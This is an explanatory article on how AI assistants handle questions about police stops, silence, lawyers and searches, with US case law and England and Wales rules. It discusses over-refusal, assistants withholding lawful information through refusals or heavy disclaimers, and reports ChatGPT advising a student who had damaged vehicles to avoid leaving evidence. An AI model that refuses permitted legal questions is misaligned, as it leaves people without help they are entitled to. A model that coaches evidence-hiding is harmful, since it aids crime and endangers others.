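# How AI assistants answer know-your-rights questions about police encounters

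## Know-your-rights questions and the assistants that answer them

A know-your-rights question is about what a person may lawfully do, or decline to do, when dealing with police or other officers. An example is "I've been pulled over, do I have to let them search my car?" People have long turned to lawyers, legal hotlines and printed leaflets for answers. Some now ask an AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

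In the United States the driver can refuse a search of the car and should say so aloud, but police may have grounds to search without consent. A full answer therefore needs several parts, though they fit into one short paragraph on a phone screen. The ACLU of San Diego and Imperial Counties, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that a refusal may not stop the search but will protect the person's rights if the case reaches court. It also notes an exception for people under a "fourth waiver", who have given up their constitutional protection against searches, usually as a condition of probation or parole. The ACLU of Illinois' *What to Do If You're Stopped By Police* explains that police can in certain cases search the car without a warrant if they have probable cause, roughly solid grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The driver still has to show a licence, registration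 and proof of insurance, and should not physically resist.

An assistant might instead reply that laws vary and that the driver should consult an attorney, which is true but of little use during the stop. It might decline to discuss the matter. Or it might explain the right to refuse, then go on to give tips on hiding things from the officer or getting away before the stop is over.

ChatGPT gave a mixed reply of this last sort, combining lawful and unlawful advice, to Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student who had damaged 17 vehicles. According to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026), a police transcript shows the chatbot advising Schaefer to stay quiet, as a defence lawyer might have, and to avoid leaving evidence. Schaefer later pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received probation. He was asking about a crime he had just committed, so the case is poor evidence of what happens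 to drivers with ordinary questions.

### The basic legal terms

Under US law, the more an officer restricts a person's freedom, the stronger the justification the officer needs. In a voluntary encounter, the officer needs no particular reason to approach and talk to someone, and the person is free to leave. An investigative stop is a brief detention that the person may not leave, and it requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts, more than a hunch, that point to involvement in a crime. A traffic stop is also a detention, and a suspected traffic offence is enough to justify it. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. This is a higher standard than reasonable suspicion but well below the proof needed for a conviction. A warrant is a judge's written authorisation to search a particular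 place or arrest a particular person, and the judge must find probable cause before signing it.

Searches have their own thresholds. Chicago's police oversight commission tells residents in its slides (CCPSA (2025)) that an officer may pat someone down only for weapons, and only with reasonable suspicion that the person is carrying one. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, and the ACLU's *Stopped by Police* advises people to talk through the door and have the officer hold the warrant up to a window. Most of these thresholds don't apply if the person consents. If the driver says yes, the officer may search the car without any suspicion about what is in it, which is why the question matters so much to someone who does not know the answer.

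During a police encounter, a person often cannot tell a conversation from a detention, so guides recommend asking. The Santa Clara County Alternate Defender's Office, on its *Know Your Rights* page, advises people to ask whether they are free to go and, if they are not, to identify themselves truthfully. Requests for consent can be just as hard to recognise. The University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026) describes an analysis of thousands of New York police body-camera recordings, which found widespread use of unclear language during consent searches. Rob Voigt, the study's lead author, told UC Davis that this raises doubts about whether people understand that they can refuse. Some of the people who most need to ask about a search may not realise that an officer has just asked for their permission.

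### Who publishes know-your-rights material

Know-your-rights material is short, plain-language guidance that comes as wallet cards, leaflets, web pages and workshops. The ACLU's *Stopped by Police* is a typical example. It covers street stops, car stops, officers at the door and arrests. For each, it lists rights and ways to reduce risk, and explains what to do if officers violate those rights. The ACLU's *Know Your Rights* hub offers similar guidance on airports, the border zone and encounters with troops, in English and Spanish.

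Immigrant legal centres publish a great deal of know-your-rights material. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC) prints red cards that state a person's rights and that the holder can show to an officer. The ILRC's *Winter Newsletter 2025* (2025) reports that the centre had distributed more than ten million cards since the 2024 election. Since the programme began, the centre has received requests for about 12.7 million cards in Spanish and 2.7 million in English, followed by Arabic, Haitian Creole and Chinese. NextGen Policy's *"Know Your Rights" Resources* also lists guides from a Catholic immigration network and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that covers phone safety at protests.

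Public defenders, whom the government pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, also write guides. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Know Your Rights!* (2026) brochure tells people not to discuss their case with police or anyone else and warns that the jail records calls to family and friends. The Broward Public Defender's *Early Representation Process* page gives readers a line to say: "Officer, I am not resisting arrest and I do not consent to any searches."

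These guides supply wording, suggest when to use it, and recommend tactics such as asking whether one is free to leave. Below its list of rights, the ACLU of Maine also lists responsibilities, including not obstructing the police, not lying and not giving false documents. The Santa Clara defenders add that people should not run from an officer. An assistant that gives a driver word-for-word help with refusing a search is doing what publicly funded lawyers already do in print, so being practical cannot by itself make the help improper.

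Knowing a right does not make it safe to use. The better guides include this risk, but an answer that covers only the law omits it. Alisa Blair, a deputy public defender quoted in the LA County Public Defender's *Know your rights more complicated than it appears*, described cases in which resisting arrest is the only alleged crime and the client was often just trying to assert a right. The ACLU of Northern California's (2020) separate guide for Black and Brown people warns against emptying one's pockets or reaching towards the waistband as an officer approaches, because police have shot people and then falsely claimed that they were reaching for a gun.

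### Why people ask an assistant, and how many do

Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can answer follow-up questions and respond to the facts a person types in, at any hour and in most languages. The Kansas defence lawyer Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, gives the example of a court notice that arrives on a Friday evening, when no law office will open until Monday. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that some people told the assistant they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

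People began asking chatbots know-your-rights questions soon after ChatGPT appeared. The lawyer Matthew Weiss, for example, asked it how to answer common questions during a traffic stop and published its reply with his comments as *New York Traffic Lawyer vs. ChatGPT*. Chatbot use in general has since grown. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) summarises a Pew survey in which 49% of US adults said they had used one, up from 33% in 2024. About four in ten use them to search for information, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults that February.

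Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) reports that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% are open to doing so. Clio sells software to law firms and has an interest in the trend, so the figure deserves some caution. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) survey, however, only 27% of US adults would allow AI to give personalised legal advice, while 45% would not.

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports the most careful count, from a UK survey of 3,287 people that the law-reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with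 1.9 for non-users, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone. But chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

None of this measures questions about police. The conversations that people shared with JUSTICE were mostly about shops, landlords and employers, and the closest to a police encounter came from a person who had heard from a bailiff and wanted a script for the phone call. The reassuring 6% may not carry over to a traffic stop, where a driver has minutes to compare sources rather than the days available in a consumer dispute. Anthropic's study counted legal matters as one of nine kinds of personal guidance but left out questions that seek objective information, so its data would probably include "should I let them search my car?" but not "do I have to?" A sizeable minority of people take legal questions to assistants, but how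 many of those questions concern police is unknown.

### How an assistant comes to answer as it does

An assistant's developer starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it further to follow a published description of how it should behave, known as a model specification. OpenAI's is the Model Spec and Anthropic's is its constitution. In Anthropic's guidance study, for example, researchers wrote artificial scenarios, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses followed the constitution. They wanted to stop Claude from flattering people who asked about their relationships, but a developer could use the same method to train an assistant to answer questions about police stops.

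OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, from defaults, which people can change. It also sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI's come first, then those of the operator (a business or person who builds a product on the model), then the user's. A bank could tell its customer-service bot to discuss only banking. A driver who asked that bot about a police search would get no answer because the question was off topic, not because it involved police or crime.

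Two further layers sit outside the model. The usage policy is a set of contract rules on what people may use the assistant for, and the developer can enforce it against their accounts. Separate monitoring and filtering programs can flag or block a message regardless of what the model would have written. Someone who is refused usually cannot tell which layer produced the refusal.

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation that comes up in use. It also concedes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. In a police encounter, a driver with nothing to hide and a driver with stolen goods in the boot can both ask whether they may refuse consent to a search. The law gives them the same right to refuse, so the assistant does not need to know which one is asking, but the difference matters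 a great deal once a driver asks what to do about the stolen goods.

### Three ways to get it wrong

One error is to withhold lawful information. Developers and researchers call this over-refusal, and it includes both flat refusals and replies with so many disclaimers that they contain no usable answer. A driver who gets such a reply may consent to a search simply because an officer asked, and so give up a right that would have mattered in court. This does the most harm to people who have no lawyer to call.

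The opposite error is coaching, which means giving someone tailored, practical help with unlawful conduct such as interfering with officers, hiding evidence or running away. Coaching can endanger officers and bystanders, and someone who follows it can turn a speeding ticket into a criminal charge. Developers cannot easily reduce both errors at once. A filter strict enough to block every request for help with evading police will also block people who ask whether they may walk away from an officer, which they may do in a voluntary encounter.

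An assistant can avoid both and still give a confident answer that is legally wrong. Davies describes a chatbot that cites a promising Tennessee ruling to a client facing a charge in Kansas. The client may find the case on a court's website and feel reassured, though Kansas courts may follow a different rule. An answer can also be wrong because the assistant is missing a fact. Most American drivers can be correctly told "You can refuse" when police ask to search their car, but not a driver who is under a search waiver and didn't think to mention it. That answer would also mislead drivers in England and Wales, where police usually search cars in the street under statutory powers that don't depend on the driver's agreement.

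Misstating the law can also lead to the harm that rules against coaching are meant to prevent. If an assistant tells a driver that police may never search a car once the driver has refused, the driver may try to block a search that the officer is entitled to make, even though the reply did not encourage resistance. Weiss's early exchange with ChatGPT contains a milder error. The chatbot suggested that a driver asked about the reason for the stop could say that they were not sure, and Weiss agreed, reasoning that one should never admit to the violation. That answer is honest only if the driver really does not know the reason. Otherwise it is a lie, which the ACLU's guides warn against, and the right to remain silent does not include a right to lie.

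## Staying silent and asking for a lawyer

The right to remain silent comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from forcing anyone accused of a crime to be "a witness against himself". This protection, which lawyers call the privilege against self-incrimination, also applies outside the courtroom. In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), the US Supreme Court repeated its long-standing rule that a person may refuse to answer official questions in any proceeding, formal or informal, if the answers might incriminate them in a later prosecution.

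The right to have a lawyer during questioning is narrower than the right to stay silent. A suspect has no constitutional right to a lawyer until formal criminal proceedings begin, when the Sixth Amendment guarantees one, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Davis v. United States* (1994). *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) gives suspects some earlier protection during custodial interrogation, meaning police questioning of a person who is under arrest or held to a comparable degree. Before it starts, police must tell the suspect that they may remain silent, that the prosecution can use what they say, that they may have a lawyer present, and that the state will appoint one if they cannot afford it. An ordinary traffic stop usually doesn't count as custody, so the officer need not provide a lawyer to a driver who asks for one at the roadside.

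A person usually has to claim these rights (lawyers say "invoke") for them to have full effect. "You have the right to remain silent" is therefore true but can mislead, because someone who just stays silent may not have claimed the right.

### Talking to an officer by choice

In a voluntary encounter, a person may decline to answer any question, including one about their name. Keeping quiet can hurt them later if the conversation turns out to concern a crime and the case reaches a jury.

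In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had taken that risk. Someone had shot two brothers dead in their Houston home in December 1992, and police visited Genovevo Salinas, who had been at the brothers' party the night before. He handed over his shotgun and went with the officers to the station, where they interviewed him for about an hour. He was free to leave at any time. He answered questions until an officer asked whether the gun would match the shell casings from the scene, and then he fell silent. At trial, the prosecutor told the jury that an innocent person would have denied it. The jury convicted him, and he received a 20-year sentence.

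The Court upheld the conviction five to four, but the five justices disagreed on the reason. Justice Alito, writing for three of them, held that Salinas lost because he never said he was relying on the privilege, which would have been "a simple matter". Justices Thomas and Scalia would have ruled against him even if he had said so, since in their view a prosecutor who comments on silence does not compel anyone to testify. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the reason for the silence was obvious because Salinas was a suspect in a police station, without a lawyer, being asked a question meant to find out whether he was guilty of murder. According to SCOTUSblog's *Details*, Alito's narrower reasoning is the controlling rule.

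So a person who wants to stay silent in a voluntary interview should say that they are using their Fifth Amendment right. Prosecutors might still be able to use that express refusal as evidence of guilt. Federal appeals courts had disagreed on this question, and the Court took the case to settle it but decided the case without answering. An assistant can correctly tell a user that claiming the right aloud protects them better than saying nothing, but it should not promise that a jury will never hear about the refusal.

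### Giving a name during a stop

During an investigative stop, some states require people to say who they are, but not to answer other questions. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004). A caller had reported a man assaulting a woman in a truck, and a sheriff's deputy found Larry Hiibel standing beside a truck that matched the report. Hiibel refused the deputy's 11 requests for identification. A Nevada court fined him $250 for obstructing an officer, because state law said that a detained person "shall identify himself".

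The Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may require this. The officer must have had reasonable suspicion for the stop, and Nevada's courts had read the law to require only a name, which the person could state or convey in some other way. Hiibel did not have to produce a driving licence or any other document, though separate traffic laws require drivers to show a licence. The Nevada statute also bars officers from compelling answers to any other question, which matches the Court's statement in an earlier case that a detained person "is not obliged to respond".

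The duty to give a name comes from state law, so it varies by state. In 2004 the Court listed 20 other states with such statutes. In some, refusing was a minor crime or civil violation. In others, it was one factor in deciding whether the person had broken a loitering law, or carried no penalty. Some of the statutes also let officers ask for an address and an explanation of what the person was doing. Legislatures may have changed these laws since, so an assistant has good reason to ask which state the user is in or check the current statute.

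Hiibel had also argued that giving his name would incriminate him. The Court rejected this because he had never explained how it could, but it left open the unusual case in which a name would help to convict someone. Justice Stevens, dissenting, asked why an officer would want a suspect's name if not to help incriminate him. Justice Breyer, also dissenting, worried that officers would be left guessing whether they could also demand a licence number or a home address. Such uncertainty makes it hard to write a short answer. An assistant would be wrong to say "you never have to say who you are" about Nevada, or "you must always identify yourself" about a voluntary encounter anywhere in the country.

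A person may stay silent during a stop, apart from giving their name. Because they are not yet in custody, *Salinas* still gives them a reason to say that they are invoking their right to silence.

### After an arrest

The law is unsettled on whether prosecutors may ask a jury to infer guilt from a suspect's silence after arrest but before *Miranda* warnings. *Salinas* did not address this question, and Kerr (2016), a law review note, found lower courts divided on it.

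Silence has more protection after the warnings are given. As *Vega* recounts, the Court held in *Doyle v. Ohio* (1976) that prosecutors cannot use a suspect's silence after the warnings to attack their later testimony, because the warnings carry an implicit promise that silence will not be used to help convict them. But police can keep questioning a suspect who stays silent, and a suspect who eventually answers may lose the benefit of their earlier silence.

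In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010), two Michigan officers had questioned Van Chester Thompkins about a fatal shooting. They gave him the Miranda warnings in writing, had him read one aloud and read him the rest. He declined to sign the form. For about two hours and 45 minutes he said almost nothing, apart from brief remarks such as "yeah" or "I don't know". A detective then asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him "for shooting that boy down", and Thompkins said yes. The prosecution used the answer, and he received life without parole.

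Thompkins argued that nearly three hours of silence had made his wishes clear, but five justices disagreed. If he had said that he was staying silent or that he would not talk to the officers, they would have had to stop questioning him. He said neither, so they could continue. He gave up the right when he answered a question after receiving and understanding the warnings. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that officers can apply a clear test, whereas a vaguer one would make them guess at a suspect's intentions and risk losing a voluntary confession if they guessed wrong. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that suspects must now speak to invoke their right to stay silent, which she called counterintuitive.

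The rule makes a suspect's choice of words legally decisive. A user who doesn't know what to say may be unable to use the right, so an assistant that supplies the words is explaining the right itself.

### Asking for a lawyer

Asking for a lawyer has a stronger effect than asking to stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the rule in *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981). Police had arrested Robert Edwards for robbery, burglary and murder. During the first interview he said, "I want an attorney before making a deal," and the police stopped questioning him. The next morning, two other detectives came to the jail. Edwards told a guard he didn't want to talk to anyone, but the guard said he had to. The detectives read him his rights again, and he confessed.

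The Court ruled the confession inadmissible. Once a suspect in custody has asked for a lawyer, police may not question them until a lawyer is available, even if officers repeat the warnings. However, the suspect can lose this protection by restarting the conversation. Someone who asks for a lawyer and then, after an hour alone in a cell, calls an officer over to explain what happened may have lost it.

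Later cases extended the rule to questions about other crimes and questions from other police agencies. A suspect who asks only for silence gets less protection. Police must stop and respect the request, but *Miranda* does not require them to wait for a lawyer before they try again. It therefore makes sense to say both "I want to remain silent" and "I want a lawyer".

A request for a lawyer has to be clear. In *Davis*, a sailor agreed to talk to Navy investigators about a fatal beating. An hour and a half into the interview, he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The investigators asked whether he was requesting one, he said no, and they continued. About an hour later he said, "I think I want a lawyer before I say anything else," and they stopped.

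The Court held that the first remark was not a request for a lawyer. The test is whether a reasonable officer in the circumstances would understand the words as asking for one. If the officer would understand only that the suspect might want a lawyer, questioning may continue. Justice O'Connor called it good practice for officers to check what the suspect meant, as the Navy's agents had, but did not require it. She also acknowledged that the rule may disadvantage people who want a lawyer but do not say so clearly because of fear, intimidation or limited language skills. Some of the people who ask an assistant for help with a police interview will be in that position, and one sentence they can rehearse may help them more than a page of constitutional history.

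Warren Demesme's case shows how a request for a lawyer can fail. In October 2015, New Orleans detectives interviewed him for the second time about allegations that he had sexually assaulted two girls. He waived his rights at both interviews. According to the concurring opinion in the Louisiana Supreme Court's *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme* (2017), he told the detectives that he knew he hadn't done it, and that if they thought he had, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". The detectives kept questioning him, and prosecutors said that he later made admissions.

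"Dog", or "dawg", is a casual form of address, like "mate" in Britain. With a comma before "dog", the sentence is a frustrated man's demand for a lawyer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that the version without the comma came from the prosecutors' brief, and that Justice Scott Crichton adopted it in his opinion. Crichton found the reference to a "lawyer dog" ambiguous and compared it with the "maybe" in *Davis*. Stephen Bright, a law professor quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, said the court had "found ambiguity where none existed".

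The court declined to hear Demesme's appeal. It did not rule that he had asked for a canine attorney, though news coverage made it sound that way. JURIST's *Dog Eat Dawg* (2017) points out that courts decline appeals every day without explanation. Only Crichton gave reasons, and the court's order records that Justice Hughes would have taken the case. Crichton also quoted the "if" at the start of Demesme's sentence, so he may have thought that Demesme was asking for a lawyer only on a condition. That reading is easier to defend than the claim that Demesme wanted a dog for a lawyer, but it is still harsh, since he had just used the words "give me a lawyer".

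An assistant that cites the case should describe it as one justice's view and can use it to warn people about phrasing. "I want a lawyer" contains no "if", "maybe" or question, so it leaves an officer or a judge very little to interpret.

The ban on further questioning after a suspect asks for a lawyer can also expire. Michael Shatzer was in a Maryland prison in 2003 when a detective came to question him about alleged child abuse. He refused to talk without a lawyer, and the detective left. In 2006 another detective read him his rights, and Shatzer signed a waiver and incriminated himself. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the statements, holding that the ban ends once a suspect has been out of interrogation custody for 14 days. Shatzer's return to the general prison population counted as leaving that custody. Someone who asked for a lawyer last month and was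 then released should ask again if police bring them back for questioning.

### When police skip the warnings

If officers interrogate someone in custody without reading them their rights, the prosecution generally cannot use the answers as part of its main case. The case does not collapse, although many people have learned from television that it does. The prosecution can still use other evidence, and *Vega* lists further limits. The prosecutor may use the unwarned statement to challenge the defendant's testimony if the two conflict, and evidence that police found through the statement may also be admissible. A statement that officers actually compelled gets stronger protection, but leaving out the warnings is not in itself compulsion.

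In *Vega*, the Court also ruled, by six votes to three, that a person cannot sue for damages under the main federal civil rights statute just because an officer broke the *Miranda* rules. A deputy had questioned Terence Tekoh, a nursing assistant in Los Angeles, at work without giving the warnings, and Tekoh wrote a statement apologising for touching a patient inappropriately. The prosecution used the statement, the jury acquitted him, and he sued the deputy. Police also have to give the warnings only when they question someone in custody, and a judge at Tekoh's first criminal trial had found that he was not in custody. If a user asks "they never read me my rights, so can I relax?", an assistant should tell them that anything they said before arrest may well be usable as evidence, and that they should ask a defence lawyer.

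### Refusing to answer and giving a false answer

A false denial can itself be a crime in a federal investigation, though it may feel safer than an awkward silence. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code punishes knowingly and willfully making a false statement to federal authorities on a material point, whether or not the person is under oath.

James Brogan, a union officer, had accepted cash from a real estate company whose workers his union represented. According to Lexplug's *Brogan v. United States*, agents from the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Labor visited him at home in October 1993. He denied receiving any money, and Quimbee's *Brogan v. United States* records that a jury convicted him of making a false statement. Many federal appeals courts had recognised an exception for a simple denial of guilt, known as the "exculpatory no", but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected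 it in 1998 by seven votes to two. Brogan argued that without the exception, prosecutors could add a charge to a weak case. The Court answered that he had not shown this was happening and that he should take the complaint to Congress in any case.

The Congressional Research Service's *The "Exculpatory No" Doctrine Is Not A Defense Under 18 U.S.C. 1001* explains that the Fifth Amendment lets a witness stay silent but gives no "privilege to lie". It also says that people outside custody generally have no right to remain silent, which is too strong. They may decline to answer, as *Vega* confirms, but after *Salinas* a prosecutor may be able to use their silence against them if they never explained it.

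If Brogan had told the agents that he would not answer without a lawyer, he would not have committed an offence. The agents could still have investigated the payments, but he would not have made a false statement. An assistant can explain this without knowing whether the user is guilty, but it would be helping with a crime if it drafted a false denial for the user to give to agents.

### England and Wales

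In England and Wales a suspect may also refuse to answer police questions, but a court can sometimes hold the silence against them. Section 34 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994* applies when police question a suspect under caution, meaning after an official warning about the consequences of speaking or staying silent, and when they charge the suspect. If the suspect doesn't mention a fact then and later relies on it in their defence, the court may draw an inference from the omission, provided the suspect could reasonably have been expected to mention the fact at the time. A jury might conclude, for instance, that the defendant made the fact up afterwards.

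Before the Act, a judge who invited a jury to draw that conclusion made a legal error. Police Professional's *Silence of the accused* quotes an older judgment in which a trial judge asked jurors whether it was remarkable that the accused said nothing about self-defence in his statement. The appeal court called this a misdirection. Section 34 now permits the inference in such a case. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Adverse Inferences* tells prosecutors when to seek an inference and how it can support their case.

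*The Modern Law of Evidence* (Keane and McKeown, 2021) cites a 2020 appeal, *R v Black*, to show that a court may expect suspects to mention facts they already know, even if the prosecution has yet to disclose much of its material. A solicitor's advice to stay silent does not automatically prevent a court from drawing an adverse inference from that silence. However, a court may not draw an inference under section 34 from a suspect's silence at a police station if the suspect had no chance to consult a solicitor. Silence at trial can lead to a separate inference under section 35 of the Act, though Reeds Solicitors' *Adverse Inferences and Remaining Silent* notes that such an inference cannot prove guilt on its own.

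The English and American rules are nearly opposite on timing. In the United States, unexplained silence is riskiest before custody, and silence after the Miranda warnings generally can't be used against the suspect. In England, section 34 applies only once police have given the caution, and silence after that can count against the suspect.

Suppose a man in Leeds hits someone who attacked him outside a pub, and police arrest him. While he still has his phone, he asks an assistant what to do and gets the standard American answer, which is to say he wants a lawyer and then say nothing more. Asking for a lawyer is good advice in Leeds too. But if he stays silent through the whole interview and claims self-defence for the first time at trial, the jury may hear that he never mentioned it. He may still be right to stay silent, perhaps because the evidence is thin or he is too upset to give a reliable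 account, but he should decide with a solicitor, whose advice at the police station is free. An English answer can also harm an American in custody, who could read that silence "may harm your defence" and talk when there was no need to.

### A misleading answer and a correct one

Suppose a user writes, "The police want to ask me some questions. Do I have to talk to them?" An assistant could give this short and confident reply:

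> No. You have the right to remain silent, so you don't have to tell them anything. Just stay quiet until you get a lawyer. If they don't read you your rights, they can't use what you say.

A better reply is longer, but it still fits on a phone screen:

> In the US, you generally don't have to answer police questions, but you should say out loud, "I'm using my Fifth Amendment right to remain silent, and I want a lawyer," and then stop talking. Some states require you to give your name if an officer has detained you, and you must show your licence if you're driving. You shouldn't lie. If you're under arrest, police must stop questioning you once you clearly ask for a lawyer. In England or Wales, you should ask for the free solicitor before deciding whether to answer, because silence can count against you.

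The first reply opens with "No", which is right for many Americans, but it doesn't specify which country's law it describes. The second begins with "In the US" and ends with a warning for users in England and Wales, so a reader in Leeds can tell that most of it isn't meant for them. Following the first reply's advice that "You don't have to tell them anything" could lead to an arrest in Nevada, where Hiibel broke the law by withholding his name. The second reply mentions both the name and the licence, and says the duty to give a name applies only to people an officer has detained.

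An assistant that answers "Just stay quiet" is recommending what Salinas did for one question and Thompkins did for nearly three hours, and the Supreme Court ruled against both men. A better reply gives the user a sentence to say. That sentence names the Fifth Amendment, because Alito faulted Salinas for not giving it as his reason for staying silent. It also asks for a lawyer without the "maybe" in *Davis* or the "if" in Demesme's request. The reply says that silence "generally" can't be used against the user because *Salinas* did not settle whether prosecutors can use someone's explicit claim of the right as evidence if they made it while not in custody.

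"Until you get a lawyer" suggests that a lawyer will arrive, but a suspect in custody has to ask for one. If a person outside custody asks, the police don't have to provide a lawyer or stop their questions. The second reply therefore ties the duty to stop questioning to an arrest. "Then stop talking" matters because under *Edwards* a suspect who restarts the conversation can lose the protection from further questioning. "Don't lie" covers Brogan's mistake.

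The last sentence of the first reply is the most dangerous because it encourages the user to talk. Someone who believes it may talk freely in a voluntary interview, where police don't have to give warnings and the prosecution can use anything they say. The better reply doesn't mention the warnings, since the user hasn't asked about them and doesn't need them to decide what to say. It also doesn't ask the user what happened, which is sensible because a chat with an assistant may not be confidential the way a conversation with a lawyer is.

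## Refusing a search and recording the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures. People don't have to claim this protection, as they usually must with the right to silence, because the government must justify a search whether or not anyone objected. But a person who agrees to a search gives up this protection.

### Refusing in words

A person can refuse consent by saying "I do not consent to this search" and leaving the officer to decide what to do. Resisting means physically interfering, such as by blocking a doorway, holding a bag shut or pushing the officer's hand away. In many states, a person who uses force against an officer can commit a crime even if a judge later finds the search illegal. An assistant that tells a user how to refuse should also tell them to keep their hands still if the officer goes ahead.

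The refusal still matters then because it may affect a later court case. If police find drugs in the car and prosecutors charge the driver, the defence can ask a judge to exclude the drugs as the product of an illegal search. The prosecution then has to show a lawful ground for the search. Consent is often the easiest ground to show, but it is largely unavailable if an officer's body camera recorded the driver saying "I do not consent". If the driver only shrugged and stepped aside, the judge has to decide whether that was consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a grandmother let officers into her house after they announced that they had a search warrant. Her grandson had to take his case to the Supreme Court, which held that giving in to a claim of authority is not consent.

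An officer cannot treat a refusal to consent to a search as grounds for suspicion on its own, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991). But refusing makes no difference if the officer has probable cause, and excluding evidence helps only people who are charged. A driver with an empty boot may lose half an hour and gain little by refusing.

Officers who ask for consent to a search do not have to tell the person that they can refuse. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a California officer stopped a car with a burnt-out headlight at about 2:40 a.m. and asked one of the six men inside, whose brother owned the car, for permission to search it. The man replied, "Sure, go ahead," and helped to open the boot. Police found three stolen cheques under the back seat. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. It held that prosecutors must show that consent was voluntary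 in all the circumstances, only one of which is whether the person knew they could refuse. The majority thought it impractical to require warnings in brief, informal encounters. Justice Marshall dissented because he could not see how someone could choose to give up a right without knowing they could refuse.

An officer who asks a driver "Mind if I take a look?" does not legally have to say that the driver can refuse. The driver has to learn about that right elsewhere, such as from a wallet card or an AI assistant.

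### Pat-downs, cars and dogs

Police do not need consent for some searches, including the pat-down for weapons that the Supreme Court approved in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In *Minnesota v. Dickerson* (1993), an officer felt a small lump in a man's jacket during a pat-down and kept squeezing and sliding it until he decided it was crack cocaine. The Court excluded the drugs because he already knew the lump was not a weapon. A person can say they don't consent to a search of their pockets, but they have no right to stop a lawful pat-down.

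Cars get less protection than homes. Since *Carroll v. United States* (1925), police have been able to search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe it contains evidence or contraband, partly because the car could be gone by the time a judge signed a warrant. They can also search any bag or box in the car that might hold the item. Officers may also search parts of a car after some arrests and list its contents after impounding it.

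State courts can be stricter under their own constitutions. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2020 that police need urgent circumstances as well as probable cause to search a car without a warrant. What counts as probable cause can also vary. In 2024 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the smell of burnt cannabis alone does not justify searching a car, and about three months later that the smell of raw cannabis does.

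Police may order a driver out of the car during any lawful stop. In *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), Philadelphia police stopped Harry Mimms for an expired licence plate, told him to get out, and noticed a bulge under his jacket that turned out to be a revolver. The Supreme Court held that officers need no further suspicion to give this order, because it protects them and adds little to the inconvenience of the stop. It extended the rule to passengers in 1997. A driver must therefore obey "Step out of the car" but may refuse "Can I look inside?" An officer may say both in the same tone of voice, so a driver who is unsure can ask whether they are being given an order.

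Police may walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a traffic stop without any suspicion of drugs, but they may not prolong the stop to do it. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), a Nebraska officer had already given Dennys Rodriguez a written warning for driving on the hard shoulder. Rodriguez refused to let him walk his dog around the car, so the officer held him until a second officer arrived. The dog smelled drugs seven or eight minutes after the warning, and police found methamphetamine. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that officers need reasonable suspicion to extend a stop beyond the time its original purpose requires. When the case returned to the appeals court, however, the judges still allowed the evidence against Rodriguez because the officer had reasonably relied on the law at the time.

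### Phones, breath tests and blood tests

The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the data on a phone, even after arresting its owner. San Diego police had stopped David Riley for expired registration tags, found guns in his car, and then searched his smartphone, where they saw photographs that helped link him to a gang shooting. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a phone holds far more of a person's private life than a wallet or a cigarette packet, and that its data cannot hurt an officer. Police can keep the phone while they apply for a warrant, and a true emergency can justify an immediate search. They can also search without a warrant if the owner consents, which is a good reason not to unlock the phone and hand it over just because an officer asks.

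A warrant allows police to search the phone, but courts disagree about whether the owner must help open it. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Indiana have held that the Fifth Amendment protects suspects from having to reveal a passcode, because doing so discloses the contents of their minds. The highest courts of New Jersey and Illinois have allowed judges to order suspects to reveal one. They reasoned that if the state already knows the suspect can open the phone, revealing the passcode gives it no new information.

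Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether police can force someone to unlock a phone with a fingerprint. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit allowed police to use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, but in 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that forcing a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumb had violated his Fifth Amendment rights. Courts have tended to give a memorised code more protection than a finger or a face, so digital rights groups recommend turning off face and fingerprint unlocking before a protest.

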